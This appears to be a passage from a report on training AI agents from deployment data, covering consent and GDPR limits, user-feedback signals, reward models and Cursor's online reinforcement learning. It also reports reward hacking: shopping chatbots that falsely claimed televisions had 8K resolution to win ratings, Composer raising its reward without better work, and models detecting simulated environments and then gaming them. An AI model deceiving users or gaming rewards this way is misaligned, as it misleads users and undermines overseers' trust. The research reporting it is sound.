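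A developer could make an agent experiment more. Under the assumptions above, the agent would depart from its usual choice in 800 non-routine irreversible actions a day. If one in 20 of these went wrong and cost $200, about the size of an average Muse purchase, the damage would be $8,000 a day, or nearly $3 million a year. A large company could refund that. Approval prompts make such experiments safer, because the agent can vary what it proposes and the user can reject a bad idea before the agent acts on it, although users will tire of the agent if it keeps proposing bad ones.

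Shopping and email leave room for careful exploration. A developer can vary which of two similar products an agent recommends, or when it sends a routine message. The developer can't reasonably vary how an agent handles reactive chemicals or discloses a patient's records to see what happens, because a refund wouldn't undo the harm.

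## How much of the interaction can reach training

A model can learn from an agent's action, however consequential, only if a record of the action, the context before it and the result after it reaches the training set. Many records don't, sometimes because nobody observes the result or keeps the whole session, and sometimes because a contract, a user's settings or the law rules out training on them.

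### Where the record breaks off

A furniture shop might run a returns agent on another company's model through an API. The shop's software sends the model a customer's complaint, the order and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call to refund $80. The shop's software makes the refund, but reports the result to the model only if the agent still has something to do. If the refund was the last step, the model's developer doesn't receive the confirmation. The developer also can't know whether the customer came back, complained by phone or turned out to be a fraudster, which the shop can find in its own records.

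The developer also receives the session as separate calls. Calls about thousands of customers arrive from one account, and between calls the shop may shorten the conversation or give part of the job to a subagent, another model instance. Anthropic couldn't reliably link calls into sessions in its study of a million tool calls.

The shop is better placed, but only if it keeps good records. Arjun Karanam, in *Continual Learning*, a talk at an event held by the investor Sequoia, says that many companies record an agent's main action but discard its tool calls and subagents. Tools often return only "Done", which leaves the learner without a record of what the tool read or wrote. Programmers tend to accept whatever a coding agent does and discover the damage five commits (saved sets of changes) later. Although Karanam's startup, Trajectory, sells a remedy for these problems, they are plausible.

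Agents that run all the time can observe more. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, then requests a refund once the user approves. An agent that keeps watching for that long could also see how its own purchases turned out. These agents run on the developer's infrastructure. Meta (2026) runs each Muse on a dedicated virtual machine in its cloud, and each dot has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

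For these products, permission is a bigger obstacle than technical access. But in September Meta promised to introduce a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta can't read the data.

### Whose records developers may use

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* announced a change to this policy on 28 August 2025. New users choose whether to allow training when they sign up, and existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their new and resumed sessions for five years instead of 30 days.

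OpenAI and Meta turn training on by default for consumers. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the terms for business customers are very different. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the terms for dots, and GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes those for Muse.

| Service | Terms as of | Training on users' records | Details |
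|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | 28 August 2025 | Yes, unless the user declines | Kept five years, or 30 days if the user declines; deleted chats not used in future training |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education; API | 28 August 2025 | Not covered by the consumer permission | Includes access through Amazon and Google clouds |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | November 2026 | On by default | Temporary chats not used, but kept for up to 30 days |
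| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare; API | November 2026 | Off by default | API customers can opt in |
| Dots on personal plans | 3 December 2026 | Follows the ChatGPT setting | Covers the dot's actions and data from connected apps |
| Muse | 7 December 2026 | On by default | Interactions containing emails or other private messages not used |

Opting out of training has exceptions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* said that if a user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's privacy policy of 12 January 2026 has a similar exception for feedback and for conversations flagged for safety review, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms.

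Even when a user allows training, the developer may have to leave out part of what the agent saw. OpenAI doesn't train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps. It also doesn't train on web pages visited in its Atlas browser if their owners have blocked its data-collecting crawler. Its coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for training on the wider workspace. If a developer keeps a dot's reply to an email but removes the email, the missing text becomes a hidden confounder.

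Meta avoids that problem by leaving out the whole interaction, but this creates another. Suppose Muse needs the dates of a user's holiday and can either search the user's email or ask the user. Only sessions where it asks could reach training, so the model couldn't learn from them whether searching works better.

### Losses before and after the outcome

When users opt out in advance, the data becomes smaller and less representative. Comparisons between two of the agent's actions are still valid for the remaining users, because the decision to opt out came before the agent chose an action.

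Removing records after the outcome does more harm. Suppose an agent drafts a message for the user to send in 1,000 sessions and sends the message itself in another 1,000. Drafting goes well in 800 sessions and sending in 700. Messages sent by mistake are embarrassing, so users delete 200 of the 300 sessions in which sending failed, and no other sessions. In the remaining records, drafting succeeds 80 per cent of the time and sending 87.5 per cent, so sending looks better than drafting even though it succeeded less often.

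Meta's opt-out can have the same effect because it also applies to earlier interactions. A user who switches training off after a bad purchase removes the record of that purchase from future training. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, which gives users less control but keeps the record of the failure in the data.

The losses also multiply. Suppose 60 per cent of consequential actions happen in business accounts that don't allow training, 30 per cent of the rest belong to people who have opted out, and half of what remains is excluded because it involves private messages. Suppose also that the developer observes the outcome of 60 per cent of the remaining actions and has the full context for 80 per cent of those. The usable share is then 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 7 per cent. In the earlier estimate, an agent's departures from its usual choice produced about 290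 useful cases a year in each kind of situation. With these losses there would be about 20, and the margin of error on a success rate of 50 per cent would grow from 6 percentage points to about 22. Everyday purchases and emails are so numerous that 7 per cent of them may still be enough.

### Other people's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including a name in somebody else's mailbox. A company needs a legal basis to use such data. For training, this is usually either the person's consent or the company's legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and have checked that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that developers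 can train models on the basis of legitimate interests if they meet these conditions. BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?* lists legitimate interests as Meta's basis, with an objection form for people in the EU, the UK and Brazil.

The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. In the returns example, the shop would normally be the controller and the model's developer a processor. If the developer trained its own general model on the records, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would need its own legal basis. The shop's agreement would not be enough, because the shop would also have to justify passing on its customers' data.

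Training on a user's mailbox is harder still, because the user can't consent on behalf of everyone who has written to them. The developer also needs a legal basis for using the senders' data, and generally has to tell the senders, who may not know that an agent read their emails. If an email reveals someone's health, religion or politics, legitimate interests aren't enough, and the developer needs one of a few exceptions, such as explicit consent. People can also ask a company to erase their data. Deleting a record from a dataset is simple, but removing its influence from a model's weights can require retraining the model.

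Agents already handle a lot of information about people who never signed up to use them. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that Muse updates notes every hour on people whom its user mentions or whose messages it reads, whether or not they use Muse. Muse keeps these notes to assist its user, which isn't the same as training on them, but they suggest how much of an agent's context can concern other people. Meta excludes private messages from training, which avoids much of the legal difficulty but also leaves out nearly everything an agent does with email.

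### Ways round the limit

One response is to train a separate model for each customer on that customer's records. The furniture shop could train its returns agent on its own refunds and later sales, without giving either to a developer that serves its rivals. This addresses much of the contractual problem and also the missing outcomes, because the shop sees them. Karanam expects a lot of learning to happen company by company, on models whose weights the company controls. Microsoft is building tools for something similar. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), its Foundry service uses records of an agent's real work to propose changes to the agent's instructions, skills and model, though the training options are still in preview.

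The drawback of separate models is that each company has far fewer cases to learn from. With 200 disputed refunds, a shop can estimate a success rate of around 50 per cent to within about 7 percentage points. A thousand such shops could together estimate it to within about 0.2 points, but they would have to pool records that their contracts keep apart. Karanam argues that lessons that apply to everyone, such as how to use a tool that keeps failing, belong in the model, while one user's preferences belong in its context. Each separate model would have to learn the general lessons for itself.

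Developers can also keep a lesson and discard the conversation it came from. TIME found instructions for Muse agents to remove names and other identifying details from what they learn and then share it, such as when users respond best to a nudge. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the overall product and doesn't pass them directly between users' machines. The puzzle-game study by Dong, Ye and colleagues showed that a model can be trained on lessons it wrote, but the researchers had the original logs. If an agent draws the wrong lesson from a session and the developer never sees the session, nobody can correct it. Nobody can reweight a lesson for a new policy either, because it doesn't include the probabilities of the actions behind it.

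Karanam describes a method where a developer measures the general pattern of customers' data, generates artificial data to match, and trains a model on that. This can give the model realistic requests to practise on. But an artificial customer reacts to a refund however the generator predicts, so the training data contains no real consequences of the model's actions. The method is closer to improving the training environment than to providing experience from deployment.

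A developer's own staff are probably the easiest users to learn from. The developer controls the files, can record every tool call and can check months later whether a change to its code still works. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists information that its researchers "provide or generate" as a training source, though this may not include logs of agents at work. However, staff at an AI company do a lot of programming and research but very little nursing or conveyancing.

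The same page lists data from partnerships with other organisations, and a developer could pay for records of work that its own staff don't do. OpenAI already lets API customers share their inputs and outputs, along with the data they use to test and fine-tune models. Payment can overcome a company's reluctance to share, but the price has to cover the risk that the improved model will help the company's competitors. Paying the company also doesn't buy the rights of the patients or clients who appear in the records.

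### Is the most consequential work the least available?

Interactions with deployed agents are often excluded from training. In Anthropic's study, the agents that moved reactive chemicals and retrieved patients' records worked through the API, which the 2025 consumer permission doesn't cover. OpenAI has enabled dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, where it doesn't train on customers' content by default. So as dots take on more work inside large companies, OpenAI won't train on that work by default.

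The type of account matters more than the stakes of the task. A freelancer who repairs a shop's live website with Claude Code on a Pro plan may contribute the whole session to training. The consumer permission doesn't apply to a bank employee working under a commercial contract, whether the task is repairing the bank's live website or setting meeting reminders.

Consumer purchases are consequential, and they are mostly available for training when Muse users leave the setting on. Their outcomes may be harder to get because shops usually confirm returns and refunds by email. If Muse learns of a return or refund from an email, Meta's exclusion of private messages would seem to apply to that part of the record.

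OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, support more sensitive security work than ordinary accounts do. As of November 2026, OpenAI may train on Daybreak sessions from personal accounts, even if the user has switched training off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

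## How users' reactions become a training signal

A developer can have a complete record of a session, and permission to train on it, without knowing whether the agent did a good job. Usually the only evidence is how the user reacts, whether by rating the work, accepting it, complaining, fixing it or leaving. The developer has to turn one of these reactions into a reward or a training target.

### Six kinds of signal

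Several companies and researchers have counted how often users react. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed about 36,000 turns by 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart reactions users give to messages from Meta's chatbot. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. Cursor has released figures for the agents it runs in the cloud, which can open pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project).

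| Signal | How common | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.6 per cent of turns (Nam and colleagues); hearts on 0.1 per cent of messages (Han and colleagues) | Usually at once | Few users rate, and many rate the tone |
| Acceptance or rejection | Almost every code suggestion; a pull request in a third of one-turn conversations and over four fifths of those with 12 or more turns (Cursor) | Seconds for a suggestion, longer for a pull request | Users may accept work they haven't checked |
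| Survival of an edit | 59.4 per cent of agents' code reached a commit (Baumann and colleagues) | Hours to months | Code can survive because nobody looks at it |
| Follow-up message | Pushback or interruption in about half of turns (Baumann and colleagues) | Next turn | A new request can look like a complaint |
| User's own correction | Under 3 per cent of agents' code (Baumann and colleagues) | Minutes to hours | The user may know things the agent doesn't |
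| Outcome, such as a passing test | Only where something measures it | Seconds to months | Covers only what the test checks |

Of the agent's code, 59.4 per cent survived, people left out 29.8 per cent, and the agent itself overwrote 8.1 per cent. The remaining 2.7 per cent is the share that users corrected themselves. People who work with agents seem to prefer asking for another attempt over fixing the code by hand.

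Ratings carry some information. New users of Meta's chatbot whose share of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still using it in the second week. But the hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users rarely gave one to a refusal, even when refusing was right.

Follow-up messages are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of these messages and found a positive or negative tone in about 8 per cent of turns. The model's labels matched human ones 75 per cent of the time, and at first it often mislabelled pasted error messages as anger. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain that Cursor treats a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence of success and a user pasting in an error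 report as failure. Praise can mislead too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found users praising chatbots for answering requests that the chatbots should have refused.

Cursor also measures what fraction of an agent's code is still in the project after fixed intervals. This is harder to fake than a rating, but code that survives isn't necessarily good. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users kept 65 per cent of what the agent produced when it wrote virtually all the committed code, more than when both wrote code. But the committed code in those agent-written sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code written by people. Users may have kept more in these sessions because they checked the code less.

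Findings about code survival also depend on how researchers analyze the data. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects for at least five months. They compared code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, with human code in 22 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the comparisons found that Devin's code changed sooner. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than chance would produce. A developer who uses survival as a reward may therefore have far fewer independent results than lines of code.

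### A reward model built from complaints

Most replies get no clear reaction, so a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react, and use its predictions as rewards. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such a model from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

The researchers began with 10,000 replies and the message each user sent next, and had a language model classify the messages. About 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages. Of the neutral ones they read, about 86 per cent were unrelated new requests and the other 14 per cent were relevant follow-up questions, a possible sign that the user found the reply useful. They also found users complaining about correct refusals.

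The full system sorted messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and chose neutral when the evidence was weak. It counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. It relabelled a neutral message as positive if the user had sent a positive message on a similar topic within two turns, which added about 12,310 examples. A separate check corrected the labels on 572 complaints about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues then discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 examples on a four-level scale.

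The reward model estimates the probability that a user's reaction y will be above each of the first three levels, and adds them up:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.5.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length. On its hard part, the larger of two versions of the model trained on ordinary conversations chose the better reply 69.7 per cent of the time. The best of eight conventional reward models, which were trained on pairs of replies that annotators had compared, scored 62.8 per cent. On another test, RewardBench, the larger version scored 86.0 per cent, while the best conventional model scored 95.1. Ordinary conversations therefore contain a real signal, though it isn't better than paid annotation in every respect.

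More worryingly, without the 572 corrections, the smaller version's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent in cases where the model should refuse, and rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent in cases where it should help. The corrections, about 0.3 per cent of the data, had largely determined how the reward model treated refusals.

The larger goal was a source of rewards, which Peng and colleagues then used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two replies more probable relative to the worse. When the model wrote fresh replies during training, its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When it wrote all the replies before training, the average reached only 58.6, which suggests that on-policy data matters here too. No user ever saw the new replies, so the rewards were predictions of what users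 would think, based on how other users had reacted to ChatGPT.

### Learning from what the user asked for

Reducing a complaint to a score discards most of what it contains. A user who writes "Could you provide more details?" has also explained how to improve the reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to use this content in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction.

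Jin and colleagues also used WildChat and classified 26.5 per cent of all user messages as new attempts with feedback. That is about 36 per cent of the messages after the first, twice the share that Peng and colleagues counted as negative. The share is probably higher because Jin and colleagues defined feedback more broadly, including clarifications and refinements that don't criticise the reply.

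The method has two versions, both of which use DPO. In the first, the model rewrites its reply to account for the user's next message and is trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second covers requests that got no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, and a reward model picks the best and worst for that user. Both versions use a persona, which is a summary of the user's preferences that a language model writes from earlier conversations.

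A judge model compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training, 52.0 per cent after training on the rewrites and 51.3 per cent after training on the user-based rewards. A control model trained on replies regenerated without the user's feedback won 46.3 per cent, so about 14 of the 19.5 points gained from rewriting didn't depend on what the user had said. In a test with ten people, the two trained models beat the untrained one in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of comparisons.

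Jin and colleagues also simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. The hints came from a dataset in which people had marked the errors, so the simulated users were more reliable than most real ones would be.

The study used a fixed dataset, so users never reacted to the model's new behaviour. The data were also less interventional than they look, because the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. A user's complaint about one reply therefore became evidence against a different reply that the user had never seen. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from continually training a deployed model on its own conversations, but they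 didn't try this.

Researchers disagree about how much the content of complaints helps. Liu and colleagues found that using it improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that judge models miss some of the benefit. In their tests on real complaints, a large model fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time when it saw the complaint and 70 per cent when it didn't. When only the response informed by the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model preferred it just 34 per cent of the time.

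Those figures are shaky, because on real complaints the automatic measure of whether a reply fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators. On errors the researchers planted, the measure agreed well with people, and even there the judge picked the corrected reply only 54.6 per cent of the time. The judge's weakness matters for Jin and colleagues' method, which discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. Filtering raised their gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points, but it may also throw away corrections that only the user could have supplied.

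Some feedback shouldn't change the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that 48 per cent of complaints contained a lesson that would apply to any user asking the same question. The rest were often personal, such as a user wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

### Training on what the user finally wrote

Echo, Tencent's code-completion system, records three states. C0 is the code on either side of the cursor when the editor requests a suggestion. C1 is the model's suggestion. C_N is the code the user eventually leaves at that cursor position.

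The software tracks the gap until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then copies the text in the gap. By then the user may have written much more than a single suggestion should include, so a second language model cuts the text down to what the user needed at the time. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal data. Some training examples have an empty answer, so the model being trained also learns when to suggest nothing.

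The model then trains to make the user's text more probable, by minimising

loss = −log P(C_N | C0).

The suggestion C1 doesn't appear in this formula. If the user rejects it and writes something else, the model learns what it would have learned from watching someone program without an assistant. If the user keeps it, C_N is the model's own text, so the data mix what users wrote themselves with suggestions they approved.

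Dong and colleagues trained on only 50,000 examples, under 2 per cent of one day's requests from the product's 10,000 daily users. The team kept improving the system during the five months in which acceptance rose by 10 points, so other changes may have contributed. Acceptance also rose among programmers outside Tencent, from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers. Inside Tencent, the share of code written by the model rose much less than acceptance, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent. This may be partly because the model learned to make no suggestion when it had nothing useful to add.

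Dong and colleagues acknowledge that C_N may be a quick hack rather than the best solution. The method would also be hard to apply to agents, because their users rarely rewrite the code by hand. The final version is often another attempt by the agent after the user has complained.

### One session, three lessons

Suppose a billing program crashes on invoices dated 31 January because it tries to set the due date to 31 February. An agent changes the code to use 1 March and runs 40 tests. One fails because the invoice is missing from the February report. The user changes the due date to the last day of February, and all 40 tests pass.

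Echo trains the model to imitate the user's version, which makes the model more likely to use the last day of the month in similar code. That may be good practice everywhere, or the user may have followed a contract that the agent never saw. In the second case, the contract is a hidden confounder, and the model learns one company's rule as though it were general.

The same edit also yields a preference for the user's version over the agent's. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, write the DPO objective for one such edit as

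log σ(β × [log(π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)) − log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]),

where x is the context, y the agent's text, y′ the user's text, π the model in training and π_ref the model before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training responds. The objective rises when the user's version gains probability relative to the agent's. This teaches the model that 1 March was the worse choice for this user. It remains useful if the user's version is itself imperfect, since it only has to be better than the agent's. But it gives no reason for the choice.

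Misra and colleagues derive a third signal from the edit, a penalty that grows with the amount of text changed. Here the user changed only a few characters, so the penalty is close to zero, although the mistake would have put the invoice in the wrong month's accounts. They prove that the strengths of the three signals depend on the user, the data and the model. In experiments with simulated users, they trained a separate policy on each signal and used software to favour the policy whose output needed the fewest edits. Other methods turn a user's correction into guidance for individual tokens.

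The failed test is the measured consequence of the agent's choice of 1 March. The agent ran the code and saw the invoice disappear from the February report. That result doesn't depend on the user's opinion, and a reward based on it teaches the model to avoid changes that break the report. The later pass resulted from the user's edit, so it is observational data for the agent. The test still measures very little, but without it the agent would have seen 39 passes and no problem.

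### Approval and consequence

A user's reaction to the agent's own action can fully qualify as interventional data, but it mainly shows how the action affected the user. That effect is most of what matters for a birthday poem. If the agent writes a billing program, the user's opinion is only indirect evidence of the program's effect on the accounts, and it is weak evidence if the user didn't check them.

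Training a model on users' approval can change how they react. Han and colleagues trained two models to attract hearts and compared them with an otherwise identical model in a randomised live test, with at least a million prompts for each. The more strongly trained model received hearts at a 28 per cent higher rate, but its helpfulness, as scored by a model trained on annotators' judgements, fell.

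Users may also approve of things that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that, in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs up than average. For the same reason, ratings can teach a model to flatter.

In the clearest demonstration, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

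When customers rated the chatbot's advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their actual score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and the actual score rose together when customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the advice. The chatbot gave the same kind of advice in both cases, and only the timing of the rating differed.

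In that study, a language model simulated the purchases and their outcomes. A deployed shopping agent could instead ask for a rating after the television arrives, when the user knows whether the advice was true. The developer would have to wait for the delivery and link the rating to the original conversation, and many users would probably ignore the request.

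## Online reinforcement learning in a shipped product

The models trained on user reactions in WildChat learned from old ChatGPT conversations, so the training data included no reactions to the resulting models. Cursor, the code-editor company, uses online reinforcement learning, so its users react to each new version, often within hours. Cursor has described how this training loop works for two products, and no other company appears to have published as full an account.

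### Tab and the choice to show nothing

Cursor's Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which amounts to over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). The existing code often doesn't determine what the programmer will do next, so even a perfect model would have to guess, and wrong guesses are distracting.

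One remedy is a second model that hides suggestions users are unlikely to accept. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used such a filter in 2022. It computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, because Tab's model already captures far more about the code than 11 features could.

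Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then showing the suggestion has

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted gives an average reward of 0.15, while showing one with a 10 per cent chance gives −0.15. The model therefore maximises its reward by showing the first and withholding the second. Tab's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

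### The policy gradient

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the average reward. Write J for the average reward in a context x, and π(a|x) for the probability that the policy takes action a there. Then

J = Σ π(a|x) × E[r | x, a].

Changing the weights changes the probabilities, but not how users react to a given suggestion. The effect on J therefore comes entirely through π. A small change in π equals π times the change in its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average over the actions that the policy actually takes:

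∇J = E[r × ∇ log π(a|x)].

The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases. A program can compute ∇ log π(a|x) from the model alone, and users supply the reward r by accepting or rejecting suggestions, so Cursor doesn't need a theory of why they accept or reject them.

A simple example is a model with a single weight, which controls how likely it is to show a suggestion in one kind of situation. The model currently shows one half the time. Each accepted suggestion raises the weight by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and each rejected one lowers it by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If users accept one suggestion in ten, the total change over ten suggestions is 0.375 − 9 × 0.125 = −0.75, and the model will show fewer. If they accept four in ten, the total is +0.75 and the model will show more. If they accept one in four, the changes cancel out.

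If the model shows a suggestion with probability q, the average push is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). When q falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the push becomes about 25 times weaker. So a model that has almost stopped making some kind of suggestion learns very slowly that users would now welcome it. Showing nothing always scores 0, even where a suggestion would have saved the programmer ten minutes. This is a mild form of the exploration problem. With Tab's volume, even rare suggestions may add up to enough data.

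The formula requires on-policy data, so after each update Cursor releases the new checkpoint and collects fresh data rather than reweighting the data it already has. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Between 25 and 33 million requests arrive in that time, though not all lead to a suggestion.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would accept 38.4 per cent of them, which is again about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. If Tab had raised its acceptance rate only by making fewer suggestions, it would probably have lost some good ones too. So either it became very good at recognising which suggestions users would reject, or the suggestions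 it still made got better.

The result and the reward both measured acceptance, so the result doesn't show that the programs improved. But Tab's data are more clearly interventional than those of Tencent's Echo, because Tab learns from what happens to its own suggestions.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for coding agents. The loop served users who had chosen Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

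In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, producing a new checkpoint. The new checkpoint could be worse in some way that the rewards didn't capture, so Cursor tests it, including on CursorBench, the company's own benchmark of tasks from its engineers' work. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

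Sending a large model to servers so often is difficult. Composer 2, released that spring, has about a trillion weights and takes up about a terabyte. But each update changes the weights so little that Cursor can send its servers a few gigabytes of differences instead of the whole model. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the live loop also uses this technique.

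The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Even then, Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy and needed large batches to make progress. They expect older data would make this harder and make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, so Cursor had to change the reward.

### What the A/B test measured

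Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent.

The first two gains are small. If Cursor's users kept agents' code at the 59.4 per cent rate that Baumann and colleagues measured among open-source programmers, a relative rise of 2.28 per cent would take it to about 60.8 per cent. Cursor would need about 20,000 edits in each group to detect that change reliably if the edits were independent, and more in practice because edits to the same project tend to survive or disappear together. Cursor is large enough to collect that many easily, so chance is not the main reason to doubt the gains.

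A bigger problem is that the account omits the reward formula, the batch size, the number of users in the test and the margins of error. It also leaves unclear whether the percentages are relative, how long the test ran and how many five-hour cycles it took to produce the gains. If the number of cycles were given, a reader could tell whether the loop improves the model steadily or made one improvement and levelled off.

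Persistence and dissatisfaction also look much like the reactions Cursor would use as rewards. If they were the rewards, the test shows that the training worked in the sense that new users reacted the way the rewards favoured. Showing that the code was better would still require an independent measure, such as the number of bugs found later. Latency changed most, and people may complain less about an agent simply because it makes them wait less.

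### Why Cursor wants real users

Developers can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, which is one reason reinforcement learning has worked so well for code. Jackson and colleagues argue that the person directing the agent is much harder to copy. A developer can use another language model to simulate the user, but the agent then learns what works on that model, even where the model responds differently from a real person.

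CursorBench gives some idea of what a simulated user would have to reproduce. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, its median task description is 390 characters long and its median solution changes 181 lines of code. In the two public benchmarks the report uses for comparison, the descriptions are 1,185 to 3,055 characters long and the solutions change 7 to 10 lines. One CursorBench request reports an error after three attempts, points to a file and some logs, and asks for a fix. Such a request leaves out much of what the programmer wants, and often only the programmer can judge whether the agent guessed it correctly.

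A model's behaviour in a simulation can also be a poor guide to its behaviour in the product. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. In a live loop, the model trains on real use, so there is no simulated environment for it to detect.

Cursor has also tried to close the gap by making its simulations more realistic. Composer 2 trained in virtual machines that could run a full development environment, including a browser, and a private copy of Cursor's servers gave it the same tools that users' agents have. These changes made the simulated computer more realistic but did much less to make up for the absence of a real user.

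### How much live learning added

Most of Composer 2's training took place without live users. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued its pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where it made several attempts at each task. Cursor rewarded code that was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice, and gave extra rewards for things like clear communication.

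The benchmark results suggest how much this achieved:

| Model | CursorBench score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 |

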